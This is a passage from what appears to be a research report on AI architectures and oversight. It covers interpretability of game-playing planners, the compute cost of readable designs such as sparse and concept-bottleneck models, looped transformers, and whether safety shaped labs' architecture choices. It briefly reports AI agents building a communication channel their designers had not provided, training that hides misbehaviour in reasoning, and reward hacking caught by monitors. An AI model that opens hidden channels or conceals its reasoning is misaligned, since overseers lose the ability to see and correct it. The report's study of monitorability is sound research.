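Several game-playing systems already separate prediction from search. AlphaZero, DeepMind's system for chess and other board games, has the rules of the game built in. A search program tries sequences of moves, and a neural network estimates how promising each position is. The search leaves a tree of moves and scores that anyone can inspect. The tree shows that AlphaZero preferred one move because the positions after it scored higher, but not why the network gave them those scores.

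In the 2022 study *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, Thomas McGrath and colleagues trained simple probes to predict human chess concepts, such as material balance or king safety, from the network's activations. Many of these concepts were present, although AlphaZero had learned without human games, and the researchers could track when each appeared during training. Lisa Schut and colleagues later extracted unfamiliar concepts from AlphaZero and taught them to four grandmasters, who then did better on related puzzles. AlphaZero had therefore learned some concepts that people could understand but that no list of human concepts included.

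The network may also do some of the planning itself, which someone reading only the search tree would miss. Erik Jenner and colleagues studied Leela Chess Zero, an open system modelled on AlphaZero, with its search turned off. On a selected set of puzzles, a probe could predict the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy from a single forward pass. Changing the relevant activations also affected the network's choice of move.

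MuZero, AlphaZero's successor, has to learn its own model of the game. One network turns observations into a hidden state, a second predicts the next state and reward after an action, and a third predicts good moves and the eventual outcome:

$$s_0 = h(o), \qquad (r_k, s_k) = g(s_{k-1}, a_k), \qquad (p_k, v_k) = f(s_k)$$

Training optimizes the model to predict the reward $r$, the moves $p$ and the outcome $v$. The hidden state $s_k$ doesn't have to describe the board, and it can leave out anything that doesn't help with those three predictions. If engineers trained a warehouse robot this way and rewarded it only for moving boxes, its model might not represent passers-by, and a guardrail that they added later would have no representation of passers-by to use.

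In 2023, Jinke He, Thomas Moerland and colleagues found that the predictions of MuZero's model became unreliable for ways of playing that differed from those used in training. In a 2024 study, Hung Guei and colleagues added a decoder to MuZero and trained it to reconstruct observations from the hidden states, so that they could inspect what those states represented. The reconstructions grew less accurate further into the future, but MuZero still played well because its search made up for many of the errors. Good performance is therefore poor evidence that the predicted futures are accurate. Adding the decoder also changed the training, so the hidden states in this version may be easier to interpret than those in the original.

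The clearest learned plans come from a system with no separate planner. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush et al., 2025) examined a recurrent network that had learned from rewards alone to play Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can get stuck after one careless push. For each square of the board, the researchers' probes predicted which way the player would later move and which way it would push a box. Together, the predictions formed a route. The network extended and changed this route over its internal steps, and revised it when part of it would not work. When the researchers wrote a different route into the activations, the network often followed it.

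Mohammad Taufeeque and colleagues found that a similar network sometimes paced back and forth at the start of a level before solving it, which looked pointless from its actions alone. Giving the network extra internal steps before its first move removed much of this pacing, which suggests that it had been pacing to gain time to plan.

These networks are tiny, with around a million weights. Their activations have the same grid layout as the board, so researchers knew where to look for each square's part of the plan. A frontier model's plan for a software project has no such layout to guide researchers. The Sokoban work is still stronger evidence than most of the decoding described earlier, because the researchers changed the plan and saw the behaviour change with it.

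### When a boundary is a real inspection point

The same kind of intervention can show whether an overseer should trust a boundary between parts of a larger system. Suppose an agent writes a plan to a file before acting. Engineers could replace the plan with a different one and see whether the agent follows it, or delete the plan and see whether the agent does the same thing anyway. If deleting it makes no difference, the model is making its decision somewhere other than the file. For a planner, engineers could alter one of the world model's predictions and check whether the choice of action changes as it should.

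A boundary that passes this test is useful only if nothing important bypasses it. That is hard to guarantee, as the Hugging Face agents showed when they built a channel their designers had not provided. A lab therefore has to log the official channel and also search for other routes, including shared files and services. People must also be able to check the meaning of what crosses the boundary. They can usually do this with text messages and pictures of a goal, but they need a tested decoder for a vector from a world model or a shared cache.

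An overseer can also learn more from a log of many small decisions than from a log that contains one request and one finished result. As models get better at solving problems without writing out the steps, more of the work can move inside each call to the model, even if the agent's scaffold, memory and message format stay the same. A lab that relies on the boundaries between parts would therefore need to repeat the tests with each new model.

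## What an easier-to-inspect architecture costs

How much weight a lab should give to oversight depends partly on what it has to give up. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) note in *Softmax Linear Units* that replacing a network with a linear regression would make it interpretable but probably useless. Rudin denied that accuracy and interpretability generally conflict but later made an exception for language, so someone has to measure the tradeoff for language models.

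There are two ways to state it. One is the performance lost at equal compute, and the other is the extra compute needed for equal performance. Papers on opaque designs usually report a saving instead. If the opaque design reaches some level of performance with compute $C_o$ and the readable one needs $C_r$, then

$$s = 1 - \frac{C_o}{C_r}, \qquad \text{extra cost of the readable design} = \frac{C_r}{C_o} - 1 = \frac{s}{1-s}$$

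If a less readable design saves 10%, the readable design costs 11% more. If it saves 50%, the readable design costs twice as much, and if it saves 90%, the readable design costs ten times as much.

### Softmax linear units

Elhage and colleagues, at Anthropic, tried to make neurons easier to interpret by changing one function in the feed-forward layers:

$$\text{SoLU}(x) = x \times \text{softmax}(x)$$

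Softmax turns a list of numbers into shares that add up to one and gives most of the total to the largest, so strong neurons suppress weak ones. The activations (4, 1, 4, 1) become roughly (2, 0, 2, 0). A single activation of 4 stays close to 4, but four activations of 1 each shrink to a quarter. This encourages the model to put a concept in one neuron rather than spread it over many.

By itself, the change made models perform like ordinary models 30% to 50% smaller, and the loss was greater for larger models. Rescaling the function's output removed this loss. Models with up to 50 billion weights then performed like ordinary models 0.95 to 1.05 times their size.

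To measure interpretability, evaluators spent a minute or two on each neuron without knowing which model it came from. They counted a neuron as interpretable if one rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. The share of interpretable neurons rose from about 35% to 60% in models with up to 40 layers, but only from 33% to 42% in the largest model, which had 64.

The rescaling step may have restored performance by undoing part of the change. It divides a vector by its size, so a pattern that softmax had shrunk almost to nothing can return to full strength. Elhage and colleagues found evidence that some features survived this way, hidden and even harder to interpret than before. They also later grew more pessimistic about their test, because a neuron's strongest activations may all fit one concept while its weaker ones do not.

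### Weight-sparse transformers

A stricter constraint produced much clearer results but had far greater drawbacks. At OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code for *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every table to zero. The sparsest models kept about one weight in a thousand, so each neuron could connect to only a few others.

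The researchers tested the models on 20 simple choices, such as whether to close quoted text with a single or double quotation mark. For each choice, they removed as much of the model as they could while it still performed well. The circuits that remained were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same prediction error. The one for quotation marks needed nine connections. One neuron detects the opening mark, another records which kind it is, and an attention head copies that information to the end of the text.

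Another circuit computes how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal from opening brackets over the whole text. The researchers predicted that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. Both this model and ordinary models of similar ability made this error. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that people can explain a substantial fraction of the individual nonzero weights, far more than in ordinary models.

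Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute, in training and in use, as ordinary models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues found it hard to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable, and they do not expect the method to produce a frontier model. They suggest training a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with learned translations between their activations, to explain a narrow behaviour such as deception. A lab would then pay for the sparse model from its research budget, and its product would cost the same to run.

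### Specialised experts and named concepts

Mixture-of-experts models offer a kind of sparsity with fewer drawbacks, since the router already leaves most of the model unused for each token. In *Monet* (2025), Jungwoo Park and colleagues split each layer into 262,144 tiny experts, hoping each would hold a single concept. They built these by combining 512 first halves with 512 second halves, which kept the number of weights manageable. They reported performance close to that of ordinary models of similar size, up to about 4 billion weights, and could remove knowledge of a subject by switching off the relevant experts. Any mixture-of-experts design may provide part of this benefit, since Herbst and colleagues could cleanly match neurons in ordinary experts to concepts.

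The company Guide Labs tried naming the concepts in advance. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe its Steerling-8B, a diffusion language model with 8 billion weights. The team labelled more than a trillion tokens of training text with about 33,000 concepts and trained the model to recognise them. Just before the output, the model splits its final vector into three parts, so the score of a possible token $y$ is an exact sum:

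$$\text{score}(y) = k \cdot w_y + u \cdot w_y + \varepsilon \cdot w_y$$

Here $k$ comes from the named concepts, $u$ from additional concepts the model learned on its own, and $\varepsilon$ is the remainder. An overseer can calculate how much each named concept added to a word's score, and can suppress a concept without retraining the model. About 88% of the total came through $k$ and $u$, but that figure includes the unnamed concepts in $u$. The layers before the sum are an ordinary transformer, so the sum doesn't show how the model computed its concepts.

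To estimate how the concept layer affects performance, the team trained models with and without it over a thousandfold range of compute. They report that the layer shifts the curve of performance against compute by a small, fixed offset, and that the penalty does not grow with scale. The layer makes up 89% of the weights in a 10-million-weight model but only about 4% in Steerling-8B.

Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark scores of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much compute. This is encouraging, but those models had different data and designs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the concept layer's effect on performance. Steerling's prediction error was 2.72, somewhat higher than the 2.61 the team expected from the small models, and the compute figures leave out the work of labelling the text.

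Madsen and colleagues also tried removing $\varepsilon$, so that every prediction had to go through a concept, but the model lost so much capability that they put $\varepsilon$ back. Similarly, softmax linear units became competitive only after the rescaling step let unreadable features through. When a readable design seems to lose almost no capability, a lab should therefore check how much information still bypasses the readable part. A model can become easier to read without losing capability, though, as Cammarata's image model did through design improvements.

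### What looping saves

Choosing a readable architecture can also mean turning down an opaque design that would perform better. Looped transformers are the best-measured example. In the Fortune article *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future...*, Kahn (2026) wrote that studies had shown them matching standard transformers with 50% to 90% less computing power. Kahn doesn't name the studies, and papers that hold compute fixed report much smaller savings.

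The studies of Ouro and Huginn, the best-known looped models, did not hold computation fixed. *SMELT* (2026), by researchers at Tsinghua University, ByteDance and elsewhere, lists both among studies in which the looped model did more computation. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Loop the Loopies!* that the 2.6-billion-weight Ouro runs its layers four times, so it should be compared with an ordinary model with about 10.4 billion weights. By the same reasoning, Huginn with 32 loops should be compared with a model with 112 billion.

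Compared with that rival, Ouro stores 75% fewer weights but does about as much computation. Running a whole stack $r$ times cuts the stored weights by $1 - 1/r$, which is 50% for two loops and 90% for ten. The figures in Fortune may describe a reduction in weights that was mistaken for a reduction in compute, but nobody can check this without knowing which studies the article referred to.

*SMELT* gives the cleanest measurement because it compares ordinary and looped models with the same computation per token, total weights and memory for attention. In one pair, the ordinary model has 12 layers, a width of 1,280 and 192 experts per layer. The looped version runs the middle six layers twice, for 18 layer runs in all. Its width is reduced to 1,056 to offset the extra computation, and it has 288 experts per layer to keep the total weights the same.

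The researchers trained 16 such pairs, the largest with 54 billion weights. By their fitted curves, looping saved 6.8% to 10.0% of training compute at a budget of $10^{20}$ operations and 14.7% to 18.0% at $10^{21}$. Benchmark scores improved by more than expected from the lower prediction error, and code gained the most among the types of training text. A lab that sells coding agents may therefore benefit more from looping than these percentages show.

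Gao, Chen and colleagues matched training time instead. Their Loopie model has 20 billion weights, uses 2 billion per token and runs each layer twice. After about 600 billion tokens of training, it overtook an ordinary model with 30 billion weights that uses 3 billion per token. By a simple count, Loopie did 42% more computation in each step. It took no longer because storing fewer layers freed memory, which let each chip process larger batches. Loopie was therefore better for the same training time, with a third fewer weights, but this isn't evidence of a 50% cut in computation.

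*Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts* (2026) found that, at equal training compute, a looped model matched an ordinary one of twice its size on reasoning tests but did worse overall and used more computation to answer.

### Why two loops have beaten more

For a model with $L$ stored layers, width $D$ and $R$ loops, training compute per token grows roughly as $L D^2 R$. On a fixed compute budget, adding loops therefore requires a narrower model, fewer stored layers or less training text. In a test with a small model, *SMELT* found a prediction error of 1.945 without looping, 1.926 with two loops, 1.939 with three and 1.936 with four.

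A repeated layer also adds less than a new one. *SMELT* cites an estimate by Schwethelm and colleagues that $r$ runs of a layer are worth about $r^{0.46}$ distinct layers. Two runs are then worth about 1.4 layers and four runs only 1.9, although four runs take four times as much compute as one. In that study, looped models performed worse than models with ordinary layers. Mixture-of-experts models can recover the missing weights by adding experts, which may be why running the layers twice improves performance in those models.

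The efficient number of loops may not stay at two. *Looping Beyond Twice* (2026) proposes a training recipe for higher loop counts and tests it on models with about 100 million to 1.7 billion weights. For now, though, two loops add little hidden depth. On the published evidence, a lab that allowed two loops but ruled out ten would give up nothing in pretraining.

### Recurrence in pretraining and reinforcement learning

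Designs that carry vectors from one token to the next could hide far more reasoning, but they are slow to pretrain. An ordinary transformer can process every position in a training text at once, because the text already supplies the earlier tokens. If the input at position 500 includes the final vector from position 499, the chips have to finish position 499 first. A text of 4,096 tokens then takes 4,096 passes in sequence, and the chips do little work in each. Mamba avoids this delay because its simpler updates can be combined in pairs.

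Engineers can reduce the problem by training on short chains of recurrence, or by adding the recurrence after ordinary pretraining, as COCONUT does. But the internet has no examples of good reasoning written in vectors, so a model has to learn to reason this way with much less help from existing data.

Looping keeps the positions parallel, but it makes each pass longer and can leave chips idle. Large models spread their layers over many chips, and a loop through the whole model has to send the last chip's output back to the first. Loopie avoids this by running each layer twice before moving on to the next. This order also gave better benchmark scores than looping through the whole model after about 1.2 trillion tokens.

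Reinforcement learning changes the balance, since even an ordinary model has to write its attempts one token at a time. Recurrence costs less parallelism there, although an ordinary model can still process the finished attempts in parallel when its weights are updated. If latent steps also made the attempts shorter, recurrence could save money. Suppose that a lab spends a share $p$ of its compute on pretraining, and that recurrence multiplies the cost of pretraining by $m$ but cuts the cost of reinforcement learning by a fraction $s$. The new total, relative to the old one, is

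$$p\,m + (1-p)(1-s)$$

With the invented figures $m = 2$ and $s = 0.3$, recurrence would almost double the total compute of a lab that spends 99% of its compute on pretraining. With an even split between pretraining and reinforcement learning, which xAI implied for Grok 4 in 2025, the total would rise by 35%. Once pretraining fell below about 23% of the lab's compute, recurrence would lower the total. A lab could therefore find an opaque design worth adopting just because it was doing more reinforcement learning.

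### The price of keeping a shallower design

Suppose a lab could train a looped model for $500 million and wants to know what an equally good model without loops would cost. With the 14.7% saving that *SMELT* reports for its sparsest models at $10^{21}$ operations, the answer is

$$\frac{500}{1 - 0.147} \approx 586 \text{ million dollars}$$

or 17% more. The result depends heavily on which saving the lab believes.

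| Compute saved by looping | Source | Cost without looping |
|---|---|---|
| 6.8% | *SMELT*, lowest estimate | $536 million |
| 14.7% | *SMELT*, sparsest models at the larger budget | $586 million |
| 18.0% | *SMELT*, highest estimate within its range | $610 million |
| 50% | Kahn, low end | $1 billion |
| 90% | Kahn, high end | $5 billion |

If the lab kept to $500 million, its model would be slightly worse. On the fitted curve for ordinary models, the part of the prediction error that more training can remove would be about 4% higher. If training compute grows fivefold a year, as Redwood Research assumes, a 17% handicap equals about five weeks of growth. If the lab instead spent more on training, the model would also cost more to run, because labs normally put part of the extra money into a larger model. That might add a tenth to the computation for each token.

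These figures may not hold at the frontier. The largest run behind them used about $2.2 \times 10^{21}$ operations, and even Steerling-8B used around 35 times as many. *SMELT* extends its curves to $10^{22}$ operations and estimates a saving of 19.6% for the sparsest models, with a plausible range of zero to 51%, so the shallower design could need anywhere from the same amount of compute as the looped one to about twice as much.

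Spending the extra $86 million would also do little to protect readability. The money would let a lab avoid looping half the layers one more time, but the studies of Ouro described earlier found no sign that looped models are systematically harder to monitor than ordinary models of similar size or depth. Refusing long latent reasoning would protect readability much more, and it may currently cost very little, because nobody has shown that such reasoning saves compute at frontier scale.

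### Does readability pay for itself?

Easier debugging may offset some of the disadvantages for a lab. The sparse model's bracket circuit revealed a weakness that ordinary models shared, and a lab could look for other shared weaknesses this way without selling a sparse model.

Steerling's pretraining gives more mixed evidence. In the final third of the run, a measure of overlap between named and unnamed concepts rose sharply. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, were falling by then and ended about a quarter below their peak. The team expected some of the problems to correct themselves and finished the run, which took about 161,000 GPU-hours, before tracing the causes. The additional measurements had shown signs of trouble, but they saved no money because nobody stopped the run. One cause was in the concept layer, so the readable design had also added a component to debug.

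Customers might pay more for a model whose reasoning they can read, since it helps them find out why a prompt failed. But labs also have a commercial reason to hide that reasoning. Kahn notes that a model with partly hidden reasoning is harder for rivals to copy by training on its outputs. A lab can get this protection without an opaque architecture by hiding the reasoning text from customers, as OpenAI does.

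The largest return could come from preventing incidents. If a serious incident would cost a lab $1 billion, spending an extra $86 million on readability would break even if it lowered the chance of one by 8.6 percentage points over the model's life. Readable reasoning helped investigators after the Hugging Face break-in, but no lab has published an estimate of how many incidents it prevents. A lab might also leave harm to outsiders out of its calculation.

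## Whether safety has shaped which architectures labs adopted

The drawbacks of an architecture that is easier to interpret matter only if labs are willing to accept them. The papers and announcements that introduced the main architectures show what developers wanted from them, or at least which reasons they chose to publish.

### A test for influence

Safety's influence on architecture is easy to overstate. Some designs turn out to be easy to oversee even though nobody chose them for that reason, and a lab may change its training or its product for safety without changing the architecture.

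Safety shaped a lab's choice of architecture only if the lab had another design it could have used, safety concerns counted against one of the options, and those concerns changed which one the lab chose. Mentioning a safety benefit isn't enough, because the developers might have chosen the same design without it.

| What labs adopted | Rival | Main reason developers gave | Did safety change the architecture? |
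|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Recurrent and convolutional networks | Parallel training and better translation | No sign of it |
| Mixture-of-experts | Models that use all their weights for every token | More capacity for the same computation | No sign of it |
| Linear-attention hybrids | Full attention in every layer | Lower cost on long texts | No sign of it |
| Written reasoning | Reasoning in vectors, at least in principle | Better answers | No sign of it, but safety affected the training |
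| Agent scaffolds | Agents that exchange vectors | Longer and more useful work | No sign of it |

The clearest candidate for an architecture shaped by safety is GPT-6 Astra. According to Kahn, OpenAI's researchers said they had limited the model's looping to keep its reasoning legible. Guide Labs' Steerling-8B also qualifies if interpretability counts as safety, since the company designed it around named concepts, but it is far from a frontier model.

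### The transformer

In 2017, the leading translation systems were mostly recurrent networks. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced a translation model without recurrence. The paper compared types of layer by how much computation each needed, how much of it had to happen in sequence, and how far a signal had to travel between distant words.

For a text of $n$ tokens and vectors of $d$ numbers, an attention layer takes roughly $n^2 d$ operations and a recurrent layer $n d^2$. With a sentence of 50 tokens and the 512 numbers per vector in their base model, that is

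$$50^2 \times 512 = 1.28 \text{ million}, \qquad 50 \times 512^2 \approx 13.1 \text{ million}$$

A recurrent layer has to take 50 steps in sequence to process 50 positions, while an attention layer handles them all at once. The larger model in "Attention Is All You Need" trained in three and a half days on eight GPUs. It beat the best earlier English-to-German systems by more than 2 points on BLEU, a score based on overlap with human translations.

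Vaswani and colleagues mentioned interpretability as a possible benefit, writing that "as side benefit, self-attention could yield more interpretable models". They had looked at which words each attention head drew on and found that different heads had learned different tasks. But the feature that matters most for oversight today is that a transformer has to write in order to reason at length. Transformers have this feature because Vaswani and colleagues removed recurrence to speed up training. Their models produced translations, not written reasoning, so the benefit to oversight was accidental.

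### Mixture-of-experts

Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, wanted models that could absorb more knowledge without a matching rise in computation. They put a layer of experts between two recurrent layers. On a standard next-word prediction test, the large model that used the least computation beat the best published result after the same number of passes through the data, with about 6% of the computation per word. *Efficient Large Scale Language Modeling with Mixtures of Experts* (2021) gives a similar reason for using experts in transformers: models that use all their weights for every token need more and more computation as they grow.

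Shazeer and colleagues noticed that experts tended to specialise by grammar and meaning, but they weren't trying to make the model readable. They also found that the router kept choosing the same few experts, which then trained faster and were chosen even more often. To prevent this, they added a penalty for uneven use, and a second one because uneven loads could cause memory and performance problems across many chips. Spreading work evenly is probably one reason experts mix unrelated subjects. Developers who wanted readable experts would have had to weigh that drawback, but Shazeer and colleagues discussed the penalties in terms of model quality and efficiency.

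### Linear-attention hybrids

Transformers need less computation than recurrent networks only when texts are short. An attention layer with 512 numbers per vector needs as much computation as a recurrent layer at 512 tokens, and 256 times as much at 131,072 tokens. Linear attention, the family that includes DeltaNets, avoids this growth by keeping a running state of fixed size.

Most labs that use linear attention keep full attention in some layers. *SpectralShift* (2026) lists MiniMax-01, Nemotron-H, Qwen3.5 and Kimi Linear among the models that have adopted linear attention. According to *KVBuffer* (2026), the full-attention layers keep the model able to retrieve details from earlier text, while the linear layers save memory and let it generate long answers with fewer resources. *Every Attention Matters* (2025) says that slow generation is also often a bottleneck in reinforcement learning.

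The savings can be large. A 60-layer model that stores 245,760 bytes per token, like the one in the earlier example, needs about 246 gigabytes for a million tokens. If it used linear attention in the same proportion of layers as Kimi K3 (69 of 93), it would need about 63 gigabytes, plus a small fixed amount for the running states.

*Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) presented its version as a more efficient and better replacement for full attention. When Kimi, the model team at the Chinese lab Moonshot, announced the 2.8-trillion-weight K3 in July 2026, it reported that changes to the architecture, training and data had together made scaling about 2.5 times as efficient as for K2. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* found that all but one of the changed components were meant to improve efficiency. The exception, a new way of connecting layers, slightly improved results but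 raised training cost by about 4%. So Moonshot was willing to accept a slightly higher training cost for a better design, but it did so to improve performance.

*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), Yandex's report on its November 2026 model, shows how a lab can choose an architecture. The team tested changes to the data, architecture and training settings in turn, training each version from scratch on 2 trillion tokens. Its evaluations covered factual knowledge, mathematics, reasoning, examinations and long texts. A lab that chose between designs on these scores alone could not tell whether one was harder to oversee.

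MiniMax is the most informative case because it tried a hybrid and then went back. Its MiniMax-01 and M1 models combined linear and full attention, but M2 used full attention throughout. In *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*, Haohai Sun, who led M2's pretraining, recalls that small hybrids had matched ordinary models on the benchmarks of the time, but a larger one was clearly weaker at multi-step reasoning. The software for linear attention was also less mature, and the method was more sensitive to rounding errors.

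MiniMax had a real alternative to full attention and gave it up, but Sun attributes the decision to quality, speed and cost. Full attention carries no running state from token to token, so the change may have made oversight slightly easier, again by luck. Nothing protected that gain from commercial pressure. Sun wrote that the company was still working on efficient attention, and VentureBeat later reported that M3 would use sparse attention to speed up responses, with each token drawing on only some of the earlier ones.

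### Written reasoning and the o1 decision

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, a model trained with reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought before answering. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult school mathematics competition, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt at each, compared with 12% for GPT-4o. Its accuracy improved with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent on each problem.

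OpenAI also described safety benefits. The preview version of o1 scored 0.84 on a test of resistance to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, compared with 0.22 for GPT-4o. Staff could read the model's reasoning. In the model's system card, OpenAI (2024) presented this kind of reasoning as a new way to improve safety, since the model could reason about the company's policies before answering. But a method that raised a maths score from 12% to 74% would have been attractive without these benefits, and OpenAI has published no evidence that it rejected a model that reasoned in vectors. OpenAI had also changed how it trained and used the model, which did not require a new architecture.

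Safety did affect how OpenAI trained o1. The company wrote that it might one day want to check the model's reasoning for signs that it was manipulating the user. This would work only if the model could express its thoughts unaltered, so OpenAI decided not to train "any policy compliance or user preferences" onto the chain of thought. Google later penalised written reasoning by accident, and the result showed how such training can hide misbehaviour without reducing it.

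By OpenAI's account, this decision passes all three parts of the test when the test is applied to training. The company could have graded the model's reasoning as well as its answers, safety was a reason not to, and it decided against doing so. The same announcement describes teaching the model safety rules and how to reason about them, which seems to conflict with the policy of not grading reasoning. There is no conflict if the model learned from examples that discussed the rules, while graders scored only its answers.

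OpenAI also hid the raw reasoning from users and showed them a summary. It cited user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the reasoning, and said it did not want to show users an unaligned chain of thought. The two decisions support each other, because a company that shows customers raw reasoning has an incentive to make it presentable. Willison complained in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* that developers had to pay for reasoning tokens they couldn't see.

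The option to monitor turned out to be useful. OpenAI later proposed using a model's written reasoning to catch reward hacking, since people can't realistically check 10,000 lines of complex code by hand. The policy of keeping graders from seeing the chain of thought was harder to maintain. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* describes training for recent OpenAI models in which some graders could see it. Anthropic had made the same mistake with several models. Redwood's reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis of the consequences, but the accidents show a weakness of relying on training decisions. Engineers have to apply the rule correctly in every run, whereas an architecture that can't do long unwritten reasoning still can't do it after someone misconfigures a grader.

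### Agent scaffolds

Christiano and others argued in 2023 that agents built from language models would be relatively safe, but labs had plenty of commercial reasons to build them. Kimi promoted K3 as able to sustain long engineering sessions "with minimal human oversight". The team ran K3 mainly in two scaffolds, its own Kimi Code and Anthropic's Claude Code.

One of K3's performance requirements can also help an overseer. Moonshot trained K3 to work with its earlier reasoning in view, and warns that its output may become highly unstable if the scaffold doesn't pass all of that reasoning back. Software that runs K3 properly therefore has to keep a record that an overseer could read. Moonshot also warns that K3 may make unexpected decisions on a user's behalf, and suggests writing stricter limits into its instructions, which is a product-level safety measure that leaves the architecture unchanged.

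Agents could exchange vectors instead of text, but agents that do this are mostly still research systems. No lab has said that it had a working version and chose text because people could read it. Text also lets one scaffold work with models from different companies, which is a good enough commercial reason to use it.

### Designs that fit the chips

In several of these cases, the available chips had narrowed the choice before safety could have affected it. Hooker (2020) uses the term "hardware lottery" for when a research idea succeeds because it suits the existing hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives.

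Hooker's main example is the neural network. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors were poorly suited to the large matrix multiplications that deep networks need. Progress came after researchers repurposed GPUs, chips made for graphics, which do many simple calculations in parallel. In 2012, a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network to recognise cats. A year later, researchers solved the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

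Developers adapted later designs to GPUs. Vaswani and colleagues chose one form of attention over another partly because it could use highly optimised matrix multiplication code. Shazeer and colleagues switched whole experts on and off because GPUs are much faster at arithmetic than at choosing between many small branches.

Rival designs have faced the same constraint. State-space models, the family that includes Mamba, need less computation than attention on long texts, but early versions ran more slowly than attention. Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, point out that a leading GPU of the time could do 312 trillion operations a second with its matrix units, but only 40 trillion at the same precision without them. They made their state-space model faster by rewriting its main calculation as a series of matrix multiplications.

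Hardware has helped oversight so far. Networks that carry an unrestricted state from token to token are hard to train in parallel, so GPUs favoured a design that reasons at length in text. But chips can also put a readable design at a disadvantage. Hooker describes capsule networks, an unusual design for image recognition that ran reasonably well on ordinary processors and very badly on GPUs. The chips of 2020 were also poor at exploiting zeros scattered through a table of weights, the kind of sparsity that later made small transformers easier to read. When a lab finds that such a design is slow, the slowness is partly due to a mismatch with its chips.

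Correcting that mismatch with a new chip would, by Hooker's estimate, cost $30 million to $80 million and take two to three years, and chip makers prefer to optimise for designs that already sell. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that this could entrench transformers and hold back text diffusion, even if diffusion were the better approach in the long run.

The hardware lottery is hard to test as an explanation because, as Hooker accepts, nobody can rerun history with different chips. The spread of linear attention also shows that engineers can overcome a poor fit with existing hardware if the savings are large enough. Nobody has offered a similar commercial reward for making a design that is easier to interpret run efficiently.

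### When interpretability improves capabilities

There is better evidence that interpretability research has changed designs to make them more capable. Fu and colleagues investigated why state-space models were worse than transformers at language, using two small tests related to the copying that induction heads do. In one, the model reads a list of pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1", then sees "a" again and has to answer "2". In the other, it has to recall the token that followed a special marker.

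Attention solved the marker test perfectly. Two existing state-space models scored 35.6% and 6.8%. Fu and colleagues concluded that these models had trouble remembering a token after a particular event and comparing tokens across the text, so they designed a layer called H3 to do both:

$$Q \odot \text{SSM}_{\text{diag}}\big(\text{SSM}_{\text{shift}}(K) \odot V\big)$$

$Q$, $K$ and $V$ are three versions of the input, and $\odot$ multiplies them number by number. The shift memory keeps the last few tokens, so "a" is still available when the model reads "2". The first multiplication uses that pairing to store "2" in a second, longer-lasting memory. When "a" appears again, the last multiplication retrieves the "2".

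H3 solved the marker test perfectly and scored 99.8% on the pairs. On real text, its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 21.0, compared with 24.9 for the older model that had done better on the marker test. A transformer scored 20.6, and a version of H3 with two attention layers reached 19.6. Tri Dao, one of H3's two lead authors, later co-created Mamba.

H3 passes the test that the safety cases failed, but for capability rather than safety. Rival state-space layers existed, the induction-head research helped identify what they lacked, and H3's designers built something different. Interpretability deserves only part of the credit, since the pairs test came from earlier work and linear attention also inspired the layer. Still, research intended to explain transformers helped improve designs that carry an unread state.

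More recently, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured in *HydraHead* how much each attention head contributed to retrieving a fact from a long text. Only a few heads in each layer mattered much, so they kept full attention for those and gave the others linear attention. With seven linear heads for every full one, the model matched the long-text performance of a hybrid with three linear layers for every full layer. However, the experiments used a model with only 1.7 billion weights. Sun had considered a similar approach for MiniMax but thought it nearly impossible to find all the important heads.

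Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes a simpler change. An ordinary attention head has to distribute all of its attention among tokens, and researchers had noticed that heads often put it on a few unimportant ones, called attention sinks. Xiaomi's team added a learned setting that lets a head give little or no attention to any token. With this setting, a model that mostly attended to nearby text could match or beat one that attended to the whole text in every layer. The team relied on its own experiments and noted that researchers still don't fully understand why sinks occur.

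These results give labs a commercial reason to fund interpretability, but a lab could use the same results to build a faster model that is harder to oversee. Whether interpretability makes designs safer depends on what the lab uses it to select for.

### Designs that labs rejected

The test requires knowing which options a lab considered, and outsiders rarely do. Sun discussed one of MiniMax's rejected designs because the company had accidentally left the code for it in M2's public release and people asked about it. The design was a hybrid that limited some attention to nearby text, and it performed noticeably worse as texts grew longer. MiniMax later covered this experiment in its technical report, according to Raschka's *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes*. Yandex also published some of its unsuccessful experiments, but few labs do this.

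Outsiders may not even know the design of a model a lab has adopted. When the press reported that Astra used looping, Raschka thought the reporter might have misunderstood the technique or meant a different one. A frontier lab could have abandoned a latent-reasoning model because nobody could oversee it, and the decision might have left no public trace. A lab could also drop such a model because it performed badly and later give safety as the reason.

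For closed models, the absence of evidence that safety changed the architecture is therefore only weak evidence that it didn't. The evidence is somewhat stronger for MiniMax, because Sun explained the choice in detail and had no obvious reason to omit a safety concern that would have reflected well on the company. Even so, technical reports focus mainly on how well a model performs and may omit other things the team discussed. Showing convincingly that safety influenced a choice would require a record made before the decision, with performance and monitorability results for both designs and the lab's reason for choosing between them.

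## GPT-6 Astra and the dispute over recurrent depth

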